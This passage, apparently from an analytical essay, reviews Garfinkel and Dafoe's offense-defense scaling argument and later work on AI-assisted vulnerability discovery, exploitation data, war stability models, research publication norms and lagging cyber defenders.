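The peak comes at x = N/(2p). If p is 0.8, the balance turns toward defense at 6.25 units of effort rather than 5, and the attacker keeps two usable flaws even when both sides have found everything. If p is one half or less, the balance doesn't turn toward defense before full discovery. In the article's general model, local defense superiority fails because the attacker may still be able to use a flaw that the defender has found.

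Assuming a constant p may even overestimate how well defenders do. If overworked maintainers can fix only K flaws in the period, however many reports they receive, the formula becomes x(1 − K/N) once x is larger than K. The attacker then gains from every further unit of effort until both sides have found all the flaws.

The value of p depends heavily on who has to fix the bugs. Mozilla's own staff fixed 271 flaws for one Firefox release. Anthropic reported that companies using its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and explained that they were mostly fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Equal growth in bug finding by both sides could therefore help defenders of Firefox but help attackers of a library with two part-time maintainers. Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start, which changed the ratio of the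 two sides' investments, so it isn't a case of equal growth.

### What the exploitation data can show

Attackers had so far exploited few of the flaws that AI was known to have found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined two lists of published vulnerabilities found with AI's help. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, the company could confirm that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, which was close to the rate it reported for all vulnerabilities. The number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose 10 percent from the previous half-year, while the number of published vulnerabilities grew 45 percent. VulnCheck took this as a sign that AI was helping defenders more, but cautioned that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication.

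Google's figures are less reassuring. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

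Google's researchers attributed most of this growth to flaws that were already public, and suggested that attackers may be using AI to turn announcements and patches into attacks more quickly. In one case, an AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure. This fits the patching extension better than the original model, in which a flaw stops mattering once defenders have found it. Markovic reports that exploitation of zero-days grew more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026.

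Neither dataset measures S, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found. All 1,061 vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's count are public, so none is still a zero-day in the model's sense. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a zero-day only if attackers used it before a patch was available, and acknowledges that it may not know of every case. A flaw that an intelligence agency found with AI and kept secret would be missing from both datasets.

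The rise from 8 to 11 a month is therefore hard to interpret. Attackers may be finding more zero-days, and Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with help from AI. Investigators may also have become better at noticing attacks. Or attackers may be using their stockpiled zero-days sooner because they expect defenders with AI to find the same flaws. In that case, zero-day attacks could rise even as the balance shifts toward defense.

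## The argument about AI and its use in AI governance

Bug finding and drone swarms are the two examples behind Garfinkel and Dafoe's claim that scaling will matter more as AI improves. To explain the claim, they distinguish three pathways by which technology can shift an offense-defense balance:

- It can create a new form of conflict with a balance of its own, as computers did when they made cyberattacks possible.
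- It can change the contest success function of an existing form of conflict, so that the same two investments lead to a different outcome. In the conventional view, an invader had better prospects when both armies carried the weapons of the mid-nineteenth century than when both carried those of the early twentieth, even if the armies were the same size.
- It can leave the function as it is and increase the investments that go into it, by making states richer or by making weapons and tools cheaper and more powerful.

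Scholars had long studied the first two pathways but paid less attention to the third. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this was understandable, because most of the literature was about ground invasions and often measured investment by counting troops. Technology increases troop numbers much less directly than it increases, say, the number of software flaws a team can find. New weapons also kept changing the function, which could hide any effect of scale. One of the few precedents was Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay's 2015 suggestion that defense may be harder in conflicts between small groups, such as bands of hunter-gatherers, than in conflicts between countries.

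### Why AI makes quantity matter more

Once a program exists, running another copy of it costs little, and the cost keeps falling as computing gets cheaper. Some robots may also become cheap enough to build in huge numbers. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the military analyst Paul Scharre, who thought armies might one day deploy swarms of billions of drones. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If attackers' and defenders' tools became cheaper at this rate, both sides could increase their effort about two-hundredfold in four years without spending more.

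Whether an improvement belongs to the second pathway or the third depends on the unit of investment. In the software model with 10 flaws, suppose one unit of search costs $1 million and each side spends $1 million. The attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If a new tool halves the cost of searching, each side can afford 2 units, and the attacker can expect 1.6. If investment is measured in dollars, each side still invests $1 million, so the function must have changed, but if it is measured in search effort, both investments have doubled and the function is the same.

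The second description is more useful for forecasting because forecasters can use a known function to predict the effect of tools that don't exist yet. But it works only if the tools do nothing except add effort. If AI tools also tend to find the same flaws as each other, the function changes too. This is one reason Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automated bug finding ambiguous.

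Garfinkel and Dafoe developed the point about forecasting in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a December 2019 essay for the online magazine War on the Rocks. They borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative changes, which introduce a new form of force, and quantitative changes, which expand an existing one. The dreadnought, a type of battleship from the early twentieth century, was a qualitative change in naval warfare, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts was a quantitative one.

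Analysts have a poor record of predicting how qualitative changes affect the offense-defense balance. Before the First World War, most failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted it toward defense. According to the essay, one reason is that a new form of force usually calls for new tactics, which nobody can fully predict because attackers and defenders develop them partly through trial and error in actual conflicts. When both sides simply have more of something familiar, the effects may follow regularities, and Garfinkel and Dafoe propose OD-scaling as one. If governments could predict a shift, they could prioritize applications that favor defense, investigate countermeasures, or negotiate arms agreements.

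This is a reasonable argument, but OD-scaling only gives the order of events, and forecasters rarely know how close a conflict is to the peak of offensive advantage. The support for OD-scaling is also mostly theoretical. The examples of the Maginot Line and the Normandy landings reinterpret past campaigns, and in neither case did someone predict a shift in the balance from numbers alone.

Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" bring many qualitative changes to war, and they did not expect it to work mainly through quantity. They wrote that American strategy had favored quality over quantity since the middle of the Cold War, and that the greatest effect of AI might come from a qualitative change nobody had foreseen.

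### What follows for war and stability

In their article, Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to say whether scaling effects make war more or less likely, because scholars still dispute whether easy attack is dangerous. Besides Fearon's argument, they cite Erik Gartzke's argument that an advantage for attackers in cyberspace can support defense in physical conflicts. They add that the existing theory may need substantial revision, since scholars developing it mostly assumed that the balance stays constant while investments change. The essay goes slightly further, citing "a significant body" of theory according to which AI that favors offense could be destabilizing, but it does not defend that theory.

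Dafoe's later work with Daniel Bressler and Robert Trager shows how much depends on this choice of theory. They model two identical states, each with resources of 1 per period, that decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The parameter m represents everything that helps the attacker other than the quantity of arms. When m = 1, attacking has no advantage or disadvantage, and when m is above 1, attacking is better than defending.

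If war is costly enough, m makes no difference to whether states attack. In the simplest version of the model, attacking never pays, even with certain victory, when

c > v/2 + δ(ℓ + a)

Here c is the cost of the war, counted per period like the other quantities. The right-hand side is what the winner gains. The disputed issues are worth v in total, and the winner takes the half it would not have had in peace. From the next period on, it also gains the loser's territory, worth ℓ, and saves a, the amount it used to spend on arms. The factor δ is the weight states give to the future. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may make it hold for a large portion of the world's countries. If it does, AI-enabled weapons could favor the attacker without making attack worthwhile.

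When war costs less than that, welfare falls and then rises as m increases. It falls at first because states stay at peace but have to spend more and more on arms to deter each other. Once war breaks out, a further advantage for the attacker raises welfare, for two reasons. First, extra arms improve a state's chance of winning most when m is 1, so states arm most heavily there and less as m rises further. Second, wars get shorter. The model treats a war as a series of operations that continues until one is decisive. At m = 1, half of all operations end in stalemate, so a war takes two operations on average. If the defender's advantage is so strong that 10 in 11 end in stalemate, a war takes 11.

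Bressler and colleagues' main historical example is Japan, which spent more than a century in civil war while warlords could not easily take one another's castles. Siege cannons and professional armies made conquest easier, and the country was at peace under a single government from the early seventeenth century until 1868. The example fits their model, but they also list several invasions, such as Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914, that leaders expected to be swift and that turned into years of attrition. They stress that a strong advantage for the defender is the best outcome.

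The U-shape is hard to combine with OD-scaling because Bressler and colleagues hold the offense-defense balance fixed when states choose their arms, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe study how the balance changes with investments that they take as given. If growing investment first tilts the balance toward attack and later back toward defense, states that start out well protected could pass through the worst, intermediate range twice. But in a combined model, states would know that their spending will shift the balance, and they might stop arming before they reach the level at which growth favors defense. Bressler and colleagues do not test the scaling result, and cite the article in a footnote about cyberwarfare.

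### Publication, access and a growing attack surface

Researchers in AI governance have mostly borrowed the concept of an offense-defense balance from the article without using its claim about scaling. An early example is the debate over publishing AI research. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics often argued by analogy with software security, where publishing a flaw tends to help defenders once the software's maker has had time to fix it.

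Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the analogy holds. They took their definition of the balance from the 2019 article and extended it to a piece of knowledge, asking whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and spread it widely. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, but a flaw in master-key locks can't be fixed this way because building owners would have to replace the locks one by one.

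AI misuse often exploits social habits that are even harder to change. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

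Shevlane and Dafoe did not test scaling, but their argument bears on local defense superiority, one of the four conditions in the general model. A software company can remove a flaw after finding it, but a bank that knows about voice imitation can only watch for it. They point out that this may mean monitoring calls, paying for a lot of computing and wrongly flagging ordinary conversations. A defender that can watch only a limited number of weaknesses is like an overworked software maintainer. Once it reaches its limit, only the attacker benefits if both sides get better at finding weaknesses.

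Pilz and colleagues use the article in an argument about who gets dangerous AI capabilities and when. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford a model of a given quality, but the largest spenders can also afford a better one. The largest spenders will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and could use their lead to prepare defenses, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Dafoe as a reason for caution, because the offense-defense balance varies a great deal between military cases. Missiles, for example, probably favor the attacker. In biology, even an excellent protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

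This reading of the missile result is too broad, because Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the attacker gains as both arsenals grow in proportion, not that missile attack is easier than missile defense. A ship with several good interceptors for every incoming missile can still stop nearly all of them. The lead that Pilz and colleagues describe is similar to having more interceptors, since it gives the defender more capability than the attacker. The scaling model adds a prediction about how the value of a given lead changes as AI improves for everyone. If defenders can cover the whole attack surface, the lead should eventually be enough, while in a conflict like missile defense the same ratio lets more and more attacks through. Pilz and colleagues do not test this prediction or apply the scaling model.

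In both of the article's main models, the attack surface stays the same size. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that it may not. They write that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop than defensive ones, and that this asymmetry grows with the "risk surface". They don't model this, but the article's software formula shows what could happen. With 10 flaws and 9 units of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If the number of flaws and both sides' efforts all grow tenfold, the attacker can expect 9. The defender still finds 90 percent of the flaws, but the balance never turns in its favor, because the number of flaws grows as fast as its effort.

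Corsi and colleagues say that they build on Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, but their own contribution is a taxonomy. It has six elements that influence whether people use an AI system mainly to harm society or to protect it:

- the system's raw capabilities
- who can access and control it
- how easily people can adapt it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the social and political setting

Corsi and colleagues work through the example of disinformation, where each element can help both sides. For example, if anyone can modify a model, propagandists can remove its safeguards and defenders can update their detection tools. The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but without measurements or weights it does not show which side gains overall. They recognize this and propose developing quantitative indicators. The framework does not include investment levels, so it cannot be used to test OD-scaling.

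### Defenders who do not keep up

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, engage with the scaling claim most directly. They call the article "the seminal paper on cyber offense-defense scaling" and accept its logic for what they call leading-edge organizations, such as Google, which invest heavily in security and respond to new threats. They object that most organizations are not like this, and they call those that lag behind trailing-edge. A UK government survey found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

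These organizations have often escaped attack because attacking them was not worth the trouble. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes $20,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and brings in $5,000 on average. A profit-seeking hacker will leave the firm alone, and after years without trouble its managers may conclude that they need not spend more on security. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $2,000, the same firm becomes a profitable target. Murphy and Stone expect AI to have this effect by replacing skilled labor, letting less skilled people launch attacks, and making attacks harder to trace. They predict that many firms will invest more in security only after suffering substantial damage.

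The article's notation can represent this situation. In the software model with 10 flaws, if both sides increase their effort from 1 unit to 5, the attacker's expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 2.5. If the defender stays at 1 unit, it rises to 4.5. If both sides invest 10 units, the expected number is zero, but if the defender is still at 1 unit, it is 9. Murphy and Stone's objection therefore applies to the assumption that both investments grow together, not to the function itself. OD-scaling describes what happens if they do, and Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that every defender would keep pace.

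Murphy and Stone's examples show another problem with treating everyone who wants a system fixed as a single defender. Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack two months before the attack began. By the article's definition the flaw was no longer a zero-day, yet WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. That year, the credit reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in its web software and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers broke in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. In both cases the defenders had collectively saturated that point of the attack surface, but the attackers succeeded against individual users who were still exposed.

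Murphy and Stone support their prediction with surveys, economics and past cases, but do not test it. Google found that most of the growth in exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 came from flaws that were already public, which is consistent with the prediction but doesn't show whether the victims were the neglected firms they had in mind. Even if they are right, improvements at leading companies will protect some other firms. As Murphy and Stone acknowledge, anyone who uses an Apple phone or stores data with Google benefits from those companies' security spending. But many firms also run old or custom-built software that no large company maintains.

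Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that any single model could settle the matter for cyber conflict. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, added 48 claims about its character compiled by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, and considered how AI might affect each one. Lohn concluded that cyber is "too multifaceted for a single answer" and that AI will strengthen some of the arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. Lohn describes these assessments as preliminary, and they are based on reasoning rather than measurement. Lohn cites Garfinkel and Dafoe only for the point that the balance affects incentives to attack, and does not test or apply their scaling result.

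Some of the arguments on Lohn's lists correspond to parts of the scaling model. One argument that favors attackers is that they need only a single success, which is close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition of aggregative success. An argument that favors defenders is that an attacker has to get through every layer of defense. If an attack needs a zero-day in each of two separate programs, success against only one achieves little, so the condition fails. The scaling pattern may still hold. Suppose each program has 10 flaws and both sides have found nine of them. The attacker then has an 81 percent chance of having a zero-day in both programs, compared with 90 percent if the attack needed only one program's. That chance still falls to zero when the defender has found every flaw.

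Other arguments on the lists have no counterpart in the model. Defenders have the advantage of designing their own networks and observing what happens on them. Attackers have the advantage of choosing when to strike and facing less bureaucracy. AI could change the importance of any of these without either side finding more flaws. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's definition, under which stealing secrets with a zero-day and tricking an employee into revealing a password have separate balances. They listed phishing among the cases for future work, so even a correct forecast about zero-days would cover only one of the ways into a network.
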